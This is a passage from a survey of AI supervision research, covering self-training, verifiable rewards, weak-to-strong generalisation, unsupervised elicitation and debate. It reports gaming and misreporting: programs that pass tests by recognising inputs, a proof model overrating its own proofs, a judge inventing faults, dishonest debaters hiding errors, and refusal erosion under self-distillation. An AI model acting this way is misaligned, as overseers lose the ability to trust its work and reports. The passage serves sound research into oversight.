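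Written principles, like those in Constitutional AI, can stay in use when the judge is replaced. *STAR-S* (2026) combines written rules with a separate judge. A model trains for several rounds on its own reasoning about the safety rules, and a separate classifier filters the examples in each round.

But a model still has to interpret written principles. Suppose a principle asks for the more polite answer, and the first judge slightly prefers gentle refusals to frank replies. If its labels train the next judge, that judge may come to treat frankness as impolite, even though nobody has edited the principle. The judge that gave consistent verdicts on only 24% of answers was working from fixed written requirements, so the same wording can produce different verdicts. Its variation was largely random, but training that repeatedly favoured one interpretation could turn such variation into a lasting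 shift. Developers could check for this by testing every new judge on the same old cases and comparing its verdicts with those people had already agreed on.

### Refusals after repeated self-training

The argument about amplification concerns a model's values, but the experiments that follow models through many rounds mostly count refusals, which are easier to measure. In several of them, models became less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when nothing in the training encouraged them to comply.

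*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) reports the largest changes. In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The teacher's prompt includes some extra text, and the student learns to give the same output without it. The updated model then becomes the teacher for the next step. In this study, the extra text was a harmless phrase such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls", and the training prompts were 20 harmful requests that the models initially refused or answered safely.

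The table shows how often the models complied with a separate set of 440 harmful requests when the phrase was "Excellent" and the teacher wrote the training answers.

| | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 31% |
| After training on harmful prompts | 94% | 97% |
| After training on selected harmless prompts | 70% | 83% |

Performance on mathematics and instruction-following stayed intact, so a developer who tested only those abilities would have missed the change. Even feedback from a simulated user who praised refusals raised Qwen's compliance, to as much as 64%. Randomly chosen harmless prompts did not have this effect, and the researchers had to search for ones that did. In tests of Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models changed more.

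Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect that the phrase slightly changes the probabilities of the first few words of an answer, where a refusal usually begins, and that repetition magnifies the change. If so, even a small effect with no harmful content can build up when it is always in the same direction. They tested only two model families. They also reported each run at the point where compliance on a validation set was highest, so the table shows something close to the worst case. No judge compared answers, so the experiment is stronger evidence about self-training than about AI preference labels.

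Methods meant to improve a model's abilities can also make it refuse less often. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) followed Qwen, Gemma and Llama models through 500 steps of two self-training methods. Refusal rates fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75%, mostly in the first 200 steps. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examined the problems and solutions that one model had generated for itself and concluded that bad data probably did not cause its decline in safety. Training for one ability may overwrite the habit of refusing even when the judge is not faulty.

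Smaller declines need more careful checking. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) found that an apparent 10-point fall in refusals during self-training came from using too small a test. If a model refuses 80% of harmful requests, two tests of 50 requests each will differ by at least 10 points about a quarter of the time, even though the model hasn't changed. But chance cannot plausibly explain rises of more than 60 points on 440 requests.

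## Can proof checkers, tests and experiments replace the human supervisor?

An AI judge's learned preferences can pass faults on to the model it trains. A proof checker or test suite has no such preferences, because it applies fixed rules and normally gives the same answer the same verdict every time. These checks can replace people in marking answers and, in some systems, in setting exercises. But people still decide what a check should measure, and for many questions nobody knows how to build one.

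### Sampling, checking and reinforcing

Developers use these checks in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where an answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The model writes several answers to each problem, often 8 or 16, and training makes the correct ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each answer with the others for the same problem. Each answer's weight in training, its advantage, is

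advantage = (reward − the group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from problems it cannot yet solve.

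Li and colleagues compare RLVR with fine-tuning on only the answers that pass the check. RLVR also pushes the model away from answers that fail. Neither method needs anyone to write solutions for the model to imitate.

The program needs something to check against. In mathematics it usually compares the model's final answer with a known one, so somebody has already solved the problem. In programming it runs the model's code on a set of tests, and whoever wrote the tests may never have written a working solution.

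### Certifying an answer nobody knew

Suppose nobody has found the factors of 8,051. A model proposes 83 and 97, and a program confirms the answer by multiplying them. The person who wrote the program didn't need to know the factors.

Proof checkers can replace the human supervisor in checking proofs. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the checker confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by a permitted rule. Checking requires no insight into how to find the proof. Li and colleagues cite systems that combined search with a checker and reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. They also cite FunSearch, LegoNE and AlphaEvolve, which produced improved algorithms that solvers or formal proofs then certified. Some of these algorithms had better guarantees than the best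 previous human-designed ones.

Li and colleagues count proof checkers among the outside signals, but a checker's verdict follows from the axioms and the proof, so it adds only usable information. An experiment can also reveal a fact that logic alone cannot establish.

A proof checker also confirms only the formal statement, so somebody has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians intended. If a careless translation restricts a theorem to numbers that are both even and odd, any claim about those numbers has a valid proof, because no such numbers exist. The checker would be correct to accept that proof, but the proof would not establish the theorem mathematicians had in mind.

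### More reliable or more able?

A model has to produce a correct answer before a checker can certify it. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) lets models solve problems they could not solve before, or only makes them more reliable on problems they could already solve sometimes.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is

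pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

As in Song and colleagues' self-training, a model can improve at small k and get worse at large k. In this invented example, training makes one problem much easier and removes a rare solution to another:

| | Problem A, chance per attempt | Problem B, chance per attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 1% | 3% | 96% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

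Yue and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256. The six algorithms they compared gave similar results.

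Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a common test for models, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one for 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23. Guessing doesn't explain the base model's performance there, and it is even less likely to explain programs that pass a full set of tests.

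Other work suggests that much of the improvement is sharpening. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got right only after training, and found that the base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) left the base model unchanged and used more computation to find answers with a high overall probability under that model. This nearly matched GRPO on tasks like those used in training, and sometimes did better on other tasks. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined the models' internals and concluded that training changes the final output but not how the models represent arithmetic errors.

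By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that a Qwen model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, consistently beat its base model as k increased. DeepSeek-R1's solutions included methods that the Qwen model had not found by itself.

### Problems the base model never solved

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, cites a formal version of the sceptical argument, which holds that no algorithm of this kind can make progress if the base model cannot generate any correct answers. This argument is hard to dispute when every wrong answer earns the same reward. But a check can also give partial credit, and a model can then improve at the separate steps of a problem it has never solved.

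Suppose a problem takes 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will get them all right about once in 44,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 97% per step, it will solve the long problem 40% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at steps it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly argues that RLVR improves simple skills and so builds complex chains of reasoning that the base model lacked.

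In 2025 researchers reported that ProRL, a longer training procedure, let a model solve more problems on tasks where the base model did poorly. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) write in *RL Grokking Recipe* that this gain was on letter puzzles. They also note that such evidence often comes from large mixed datasets, which make it hard to tell what the model has learned.

They designed a cleaner test based on Manufactoria, an old computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a programming language for the game and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen either during pretraining. One type of puzzle asks for a program that accepts only tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles of this type in 128 attempts at each.

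Ordinary GRPO made no progress, because every program failed and every advantage was zero. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. The model improved at first, but soon levelled off with almost no complete solutions. From that point, they went back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

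Most observers would call this a new ability. It came from the tests' partial credit and a lot of trial and error, without a stronger model's solutions. In a separate set of programming tasks about bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar elements, but mostly failed when a task needed a different kind of solution.

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) also controlled the pretraining. They pretrained models with 100 million parameters on artificial arithmetic problems that took 2 to 10 operations, then ran RLVR on problems of various lengths. A solution counted as correct only if every step was right.

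RLVR raised pass@1 but never pass@128 on problems of up to 10 operations, as in the experiments by Yue and colleagues. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 by as much as 42% on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations. Training only on problems that were far too hard for the model worked less well, because the model seldom earned a reward.

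The models also needed to have seen enough of the setting in pretraining. When the same arithmetic appeared in a new setting, such as teachers in a school instead of animals in a zoo, RLVR failed if that setting had made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining data. It succeeded at 1%, even though the pretraining examples from that setting were all very simple.

These results largely reconcile the two sides. Most of the sceptical evidence comes from school and competition mathematics, which is common in the pretraining data of current models, while most of the evidence for new ability comes from unfamiliar puzzles. There are exceptions, such as *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025), in which a trained model with 32 billion parameters stayed ahead of its base model on AIME at every number of attempts tested.

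### Gains hidden by losses

A fall in pass@256 may also hide some new ability. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, start from the formula for pass@k. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated success rate is 1/8, and its pass@256 is already so close to 100% that more training on the problem can't noticeably raise it. Standard RLVR makes most of its updates on such problems, and these updates can still make the model's answers less varied and cause it to lose rare solutions to other problems.

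In one experiment, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters trained for 20 passes over a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number that the base model had solved were no longer solved.

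Some of those gains and losses could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so the problem can appear to be gained or lost even if the model's ability hasn't changed. In a more convincing second experiment, the researchers updated the model only on problems it had failed in all eight attempts, and pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. They scored wrong answers as −1, so even when every attempt failed, training could presumably still push the model away from what it had tried.

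Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, produced a similar trade-off with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They pretrained it on a dataset with some digits common and others rare, then rewarded it for correct answers. Training on the common digits reduced coverage, the share of images it got right at least once in several attempts. Training on the rare ones raised coverage at first, then lowered it as the network forgot the common ones. Networks that started from random weights didn't lose coverage, so they attribute the loss to biases formed during pretraining. They argue that when a language model already knows a subject well, the same forgetting hides gains on hard problems, and that it matters less in unfamiliar subjects.

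Cai and colleagues overcame the problem of all-wrong groups with a few worked solutions from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts per problem to find the problems it could barely solve or narrowly failed to solve. The model then learned from the teacher's solutions to 20 of these before a round of GRPO. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions brought in outside knowledge, so the gains did not come from a model and a checker alone.

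The models in all these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters. Larger models may find more solutions for training to reinforce, but there is still nothing to reinforce when every attempt fails and the check gives no partial credit.

### A model that sets its own exercises

RLVR normally uses problems that people have collected. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead has one language model both write programming exercises and solve them, and a Python interpreter checks its work.

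Each exercise involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might sort a list and remove duplicates, so that the input [3, 1, 3] gives [1, 3]. The model may have to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. When the model proposes an output-prediction exercise, it supplies only the program and the input. Python runs the program and records the output as the answer, or rejects the program if it fails.

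The model earns a reward of 1 for a correct solution. Its reward for proposing an exercise depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

proposal reward = 1 − s, or 0 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails

An exercise that the model solves once in eight attempts earns a reward of 0.875, and one it solves seven times earns 0.125. In R-Zero, a model also wrote its own problems, but the answers came from majority votes. Here Python computes the answers, so a wrong answer earns nothing even if most attempts agree on it.

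Two Qwen models with 7 billion parameters gained 10.9 and 15.2 points on average in mathematics, although they had practised only on code. Models trained with this method had a higher combined score for mathematics and programming than earlier models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had chosen. Gains increased with model size, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion.

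The "zero" in the name refers only to training problems. The models had already learned mathematics and programming from human text during pretraining, and one specialised in code. People also designed Python, the three kinds of exercise and the rule for rewarding proposals. That rule rewards difficulty regardless of value, so a tedious calculation can earn as much reward as an instructive one. Checking that outputs are correct also doesn't test whether the model behaves well in other ways. Zhao and colleagues report that a Llama model trained with their method sometimes produced worrying chains of reasoning, and they call for training that takes safety into account.

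### A judge for written proofs

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which a program like Lean can't check, and a final answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained only on final answers often accepted proofs with obvious gaps. The researchers therefore trained a language model to judge proofs and used its scores as the reward.

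They collected 17,503 competition problems, had an existing DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to mark a sample of them. The mathematicians' score, s, was 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors and 0 for a fatally flawed one. The judge had to list a proof's faults and then give its own score, s′. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|.

Under this reward, the judge could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score, even if it invented the faults. The researchers had mathematicians mark the judge's reports, then trained a second judge to check whether the faults in a report were real and justified the score. When the second judge's mark was included in the reward, the average quality of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The second judge also measured that quality, so some of the rise may reflect reports fitted to its marking rather than better ones.

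The researchers then trained a model to write proofs and assess them honestly. By itself, it tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the judge easily found flaws. Their reward, leaving out a check on format, was

0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment

A model scores 0 if it writes a worthless proof and rates it perfect, 0.24 if it accurately identifies the proof's faults, and 1 if it writes a perfect proof and assesses it accurately. The scoring therefore rewards a model for identifying its mistakes, but gives a larger reward for correcting them.

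As the proofs improved, their errors became harder to find and human marking took longer. The researchers had the judge examine each new proof many times, and the second judge check every fault it reported. If enough of the reports giving the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no report of a fault held up, it received a 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure replaced all human marking in the last two rounds of training, and in spot checks its scores agreed well with those of experts.

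The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. Mathematicians marked these proofs, so the results don't depend on the judge's scores. For the hardest problems, the model started with 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and then refined the best for up to 16 rounds.

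Repeated examination works only for errors that the judge can recognise. If the judge has an independent 10% chance of spotting a flaw each time, 64 examinations have a 99.9% chance of finding it. But if the flaw comes from an error that the judge also makes, all 64 will miss it. A formal checker wouldn't have this weakness, but it would need the whole proof in a formal language. DeepSeekMath-V2 also depends on human marks for both judges, on marking instructions that people wrote, and on problems that people thought worth solving.

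### Passing the check without doing the task

An answer can pass the check and earn a reward of 1 without doing what the developer wanted. Suppose the tests for a sorting program contain no list with repeated numbers. A program that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates passes every test, and RLVR reinforces it as strongly as a correct one. Tests can also be too strict. If they require a function name that isn't in the instructions, correct programs that use a different name fail, and training makes the model less likely to write them.

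More training doesn't fix such tests. Suppose 4% of a model's programs solve a task, 1% recognise the test inputs and print the expected outputs, and the rest fail. One in five passing programs is then a cheat. The tests reward cheats and real solutions equally, so they create no pressure to reduce that share, and it will grow if cheating is easier to learn than solving the task.

Some apparent gains are harmless but misleading. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that a short run mainly taught the model to format its answers as the grader required. Restarting and continuing for 2,000 steps did improve the model's mathematics, raising accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% under a marking scheme that was lenient about format. A developer who used only a strict scheme could have mistaken the early formatting gain for better reasoning.

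Checking intermediate steps makes cheating harder. Zhang and colleagues rewarded their models for correct steps as well as correct answers, which reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy on complex problems. They could check the steps automatically because they had generated each problem from a diagram of its solution. Most real tasks have no such diagram, so people or a trained judge must mark the steps.

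### The pace of experiments

Experiments are the natural way to check claims about the physical world, but they are far slower than running a program. In the Manufactoria experiment, each training step checked 16 programs for each of 48 puzzles, or 768 programs in total. The 450 steps before the breakthrough required about 346,000 checks. A computer can do these quickly, but a laboratory that completed 100 experiments a day would need nine and a half years to do as many.

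Researchers can run experiments on the most promising proposals only, or train a predictor of the results and use its predictions as the reward. Running fewer experiments gives the model being trained far fewer rewards to learn from. Using predictions makes reward hacking more likely, because the model can learn to exploit the predictor's errors. New experiments can expose these errors, but somebody has to choose the experiments and pay for them. Measurements also vary, unlike the validity of a proof, so a single success may be luck.

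### Rubrics and source documents

Many tasks have no test or formal proof but have requirements that people can write down. A rubric lists these requirements, and a judge decides whether an answer meets each one. A program can check some requirements, such as a word limit, but others, such as clarity, need a language model or a person. The marking scheme for DeepSeekMath-V2, for example, is a rubric for proofs.

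Li and colleagues argue that a broad criterion can teach more than an example answer. An example shows one acceptable response, including details of style that don't matter. A criterion such as "is the reasoning correct?" treats all acceptable answers alike and applies to other subjects, but it also leaves more to the judge's interpretation. They recommend a fixed judge and cite a 2026 Anthropic system for long programming projects, in which one model builds the software and a separate, unchanging model evaluates it. The system did much better than a single model doing both jobs.

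For factual questions, a source document can serve as the answer key. A judge with a newspaper report of a bridge's opening only has to compare the date in the report with the date in the answer, which is much easier than remembering the date. Expert solutions helped the judges of finance questions in the same way. A document may also contain information that the model lacks, so it can correct a false belief that the model and its judge share.

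The check is only as reliable as the document and the comparison. An answer can match a source that is wrong or out of date, or report a source accurately but leave out the most important point. A model rewarded for supported statements may also learn to make only safe, trivial ones. Developers can require answers to be complete, but someone then has to decide what a complete answer includes.

For questions of value, most of the task is deciding what counts as a good answer. A program can check the length of a patient leaflet about a medicine, and a judge with the official drug information can check that every listed side effect is correct. Neither check determines how much space to give a rare but frightening side effect, when mentioning it may deter people from taking a drug they need. The doctors and patients who write the rubric have to decide that before a judge can apply their answer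 to thousands of leaflets.

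## Can a weaker supervisor train a stronger model?

Doctors and patients can write a rubric for a leaflet because they can tell a good leaflet from a bad one, but people may soon have to supervise models whose work they cannot judge, such as a million lines of complicated code. Most methods for this case rely on what the stronger model learned in pretraining. If that includes the knowledge a task requires, the supervisor's labels only have to identify the task, and the model can outperform its supervisor without violating the data processing inequality. Researchers have shown this many times on questions with known answers, but the methods are meant for questions nobody can answer reliably, where a failure would be much harder to notice.

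### What the labels tell the student

Suppose a pretrained model, the student, can sort statements in 1,000 ways, such as by whether they are true, polite or about sport. A supervisor labels 1,000 statements as true or false and gets 60% of them right, with errors at random. Sorting by truth then matches about 600 of the labels, while an unrelated way of sorting matches about 500. It is very unlikely that any of the other 999 ways would match as many labels as truth by chance. Training can therefore identify truth as the best fit to the labels, and the student can then label statements more accurately than its supervisor.

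Choosing one option out of 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If true and false statements are equally common, a label that is right 60% of the time carries

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits

so 1,000 labels carry about 29 bits, which is more than enough. Everything else the student needs comes from its pretraining.

The example depends on the errors being random. Suppose the supervisor instead labels as true whatever a hasty reader would believe, and the student can predict this well. A hasty reader's judgments then match all 1,000 labels, so a student that fits the labels as closely as possible will learn to imitate a hasty reader.

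*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) explains mathematically how weak labels elicit a stronger model's latent knowledge. It assumes that the stronger model gained knowledge of the task in pretraining, so it doesn't explain how that model could acquire knowledge that neither model has.

### A small model in charge of GPT-4

Nobody can yet test how well people supervise models far beyond them, so Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a small model in the place of the human supervisor. They worked at OpenAI with pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had used about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. For each task, they followed three steps:

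1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new questions.
2. Fine-tune a larger model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 15 of a possible 30 points, or half the gap. This share depends heavily on the ceiling. If the ceiling were 80%, the same 75% accuracy would mean the student had recovered three quarters of the gap.

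Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but by very different amounts.

| Task | Share recovered with ordinary fine-tuning | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | rewarding confidence, which raised the share from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap |
| Chess puzzles | near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | training a series of models of increasing size |
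| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people preferred | about 10%, almost never over 20% | first fine-tuning on the answers without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence method adds a term to the training loss that rewards the student for making confident predictions, even when they contradict the label. Like sharpening, this reinforces the model's existing predictions. In the chess experiment, each model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one. The same approach gave only small improvements on language questions and none on preferences.

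The preference result matters most for AI feedback because reward models predict preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. Tao and Li's very small labeller seemed to do much better on preferences, but their evaluation could easily have missed a difference. Burns and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy, not whether it would withstand reward hacking.

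### Copied errors

Training rewards the student for reproducing the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the student would copy every error and recover none of the gap. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying when the student was much larger than its supervisor. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 points on preferences and 15 on language questions. But finding that moment requires correct labels, so the researchers call stopping there cheating.

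The rate at which the student agrees with its supervisor also reveals copying. In the example with 60% and 75%, suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers and the student agrees with 95% of the supervisor's correct labels. To be 75% accurate overall, it must correct 45% of the supervisor's errors and copy the other 55%:

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.75

The student then agrees with the supervisor on 79% of all questions, well above the supervisor's own accuracy of 60%. Burns and colleagues found this pattern on all their tasks. The confidence method reduced agreement, mainly by making students copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

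Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones. This encouraging result may not carry over to human supervisors. The pretraining text contained little that would help a student imitate a small model's mistakes, but a lot that would help it imitate human ones. A superhuman model could therefore easily give the answer its human supervisor expects.

The experiment may also be too easy because the pretraining text probably contained questions similar to the test questions, with answers written by people. A superhuman model's best knowledge might never have appeared in text, and labels might elicit it less readily. To test this, Burns and colleagues used labels from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to train a much better vision model that had been pretrained without labels, and it still clearly outperformed AlexNet.

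Theoretical work explains why some disagreement is useful. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) extends an earlier result for problems with numerical answers, which has the form

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between them

If the supervisor's error is 0.40 and the student disagrees with it by 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25. A student that reproduces every label has no guaranteed gain. The result holds only under certain assumptions, typically including that the student can represent the correct answer, so a developer can't assume that disagreement always means improvement. The same work finds that the supervisor must be reasonably accurate and that training too much on its labels does harm.

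Other theories attribute the student's success to its greater capacity, to stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or to stopping training early. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines whether the student needs any of these advantages. *Trust Functions* (2026) treats the practical problem as deciding which labels to trust. It notes that students trained on weak labels still perform worse than those trained on correct ones, and that confident mistakes can derail training when the new questions differ from those the supervisor learned on.

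### From easy problems to hard ones

A supervisor who labels easy problems well but hard ones badly can train the model on only the easy ones. For example, teachers could mark answers to school chemistry questions in the hope that the model applies the same standard of correctness to research chemistry. Burns and colleagues call this easy-to-hard generalisation. In 2024, Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. They added that labels for hard questions cost more and contain more mistakes, so collecting labels for easy questions can be the better choice.

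The weakness of this approach is that different standards can give identical labels on easy problems. "This answer is correct" and "a competent teacher would accept this answer" match on nearly all of school chemistry, but they differ on research problems, where a teacher might accept a fluent but wrong answer. No number of labels on easy problems can show the student which standard the supervisor meant, so the one it learns depends on which pretraining has made it more likely to adopt.

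To test whether a weaker supervisor has trained a stronger model well, a developer needs hard problems with known answers. Suppose the model's accuracy is 95% on school problems, 90% on undergraduate problems and 85% on problems from published research. Extending that trend gives an estimate of about 80% on unsolved problems. But if the model has learned to satisfy its supervisor rather than to answer correctly, its accuracy could fall sharply as soon as nobody can check the answers.

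### Labels chosen to fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, removed the supervisor's labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds consistent, then fine-tunes the model on them. It gives each set of labels the score

score = α × Σ log P(label | all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

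The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all follow one concept. A fixed number, α, sets the weight of this sum relative to the penalty for contradictions. The second term penalises sets in which two different answers to the same problem are both labelled correct, which prevents trivial solutions such as labelling everything "true".

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so ICM starts with eight random labels and then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score. It also keeps some that lower the score, so that the search doesn't get stuck, but does this less often as the search goes on. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately, because later steps could correct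 them.

The table shows how accurate Llama 3.1 models became with labels from ICM, from people or answer keys, and from GPT-4o.

| Task | ICM | People or answer keys | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | 81.9% |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | 65.2% |
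| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

People were right about the blog posts only 60% of the time, so the model had an ability its human supervisors lacked, and ICM brought it out without their help. The helpfulness result is weaker evidence because the correct label was a majority vote of four people. ICM predicted that vote better than training on single crowd workers' labels did, but that doesn't show that it judges helpfulness better than people do.

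Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with correct labels to which they had added the same number of random errors. ICM's labels worked better, probably because its errors repeated mistakes the model would have made anyway, while random errors made the task harder to recognise. This explains why the method works well without correcting the model's mistakes.

In the paper's largest test, ICM labelled 5,000 pairs of answers. A reward model trained on those labels was then used to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own human labels, with higher scores for chat and safety and lower ones for mathematics and programming. The scores came from another reward model, so they reflect an AI judge's preferences.

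ICM fails when the concept isn't salient, meaning the model wouldn't naturally apply it to the task. Wen and colleagues showed this by inventing someone who likes poems that mention the sun. They asked the model which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing. The model could easily recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the question suggested that it mattered. A model can't discover what a particular person happens to like by making its own labels consistent. Wen and colleagues therefore expect people to keep writing the principles and checking that the model interprets them as intended.

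*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such methods work. Of the many possible sets of labels, the best guess is the one that is most probable under a good prior. A pretrained model is the best available prior because it has learned from so much text. People wrote that text, so the procedure is only partly unsupervised. If a false belief is widespread in the text and the false statements support one another, they will also form a coherent set.

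*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested unsupervised and easy-to-hard methods on messier data. Some datasets had a prominent feature unrelated to truth, some had far more of one label than the other, and some included questions with no factual answer. All the methods did worse because of the prominent features, and some also did worse because of the imbalance. The methods were often overconfident on questions about values. Combining several predictors helped with some of the misleading features but did not solve the problem. Earlier evaluations used cleaner datasets, so they may have been too optimistic. Without correct labels, a developer might never notice these failures.

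### Debate

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, is meant to improve the supervisor's judgement so that the student is trained on fewer errors. Two copies of a model defend different answers to a question and attack each other's claims. A judge who knows less than either copy picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. The method assumes that true claims are easier to defend than false ones, and that the debaters can break a hard judgement into easier ones until they reach one the judge can make.

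Suppose one debater states the sum of 1,024 numbers and the other says it is wrong. The judge has no time to add them all up, so she asks the first debater for the sum of each half, checks that the two add up to the total, and asks the second debater which half is wrong. The judge repeats this with the disputed half. After ten rounds, only one number is in dispute, and the judge looks it up. She has done ten additions instead of 1,023. If the original total was false, at least one half was false in every round, so an honest opponent could always point to a false half.

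When two models debate in front of a judge, the dishonest one can present an obfuscated argument, which has hundreds of steps and a mistake that neither side can locate. The honest debater may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to show the judge why. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one model breaks a claim into smaller ones and the other estimates the probability of each, without having to find the flaw. They proved that an honest debater can then win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. Researchers don't yet know how many arguments outside mathematics meet this condition.

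Most debate experiments have used questions about a passage that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. When Michael and colleagues had people debate such questions in 2023, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. In 2024 Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate, and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

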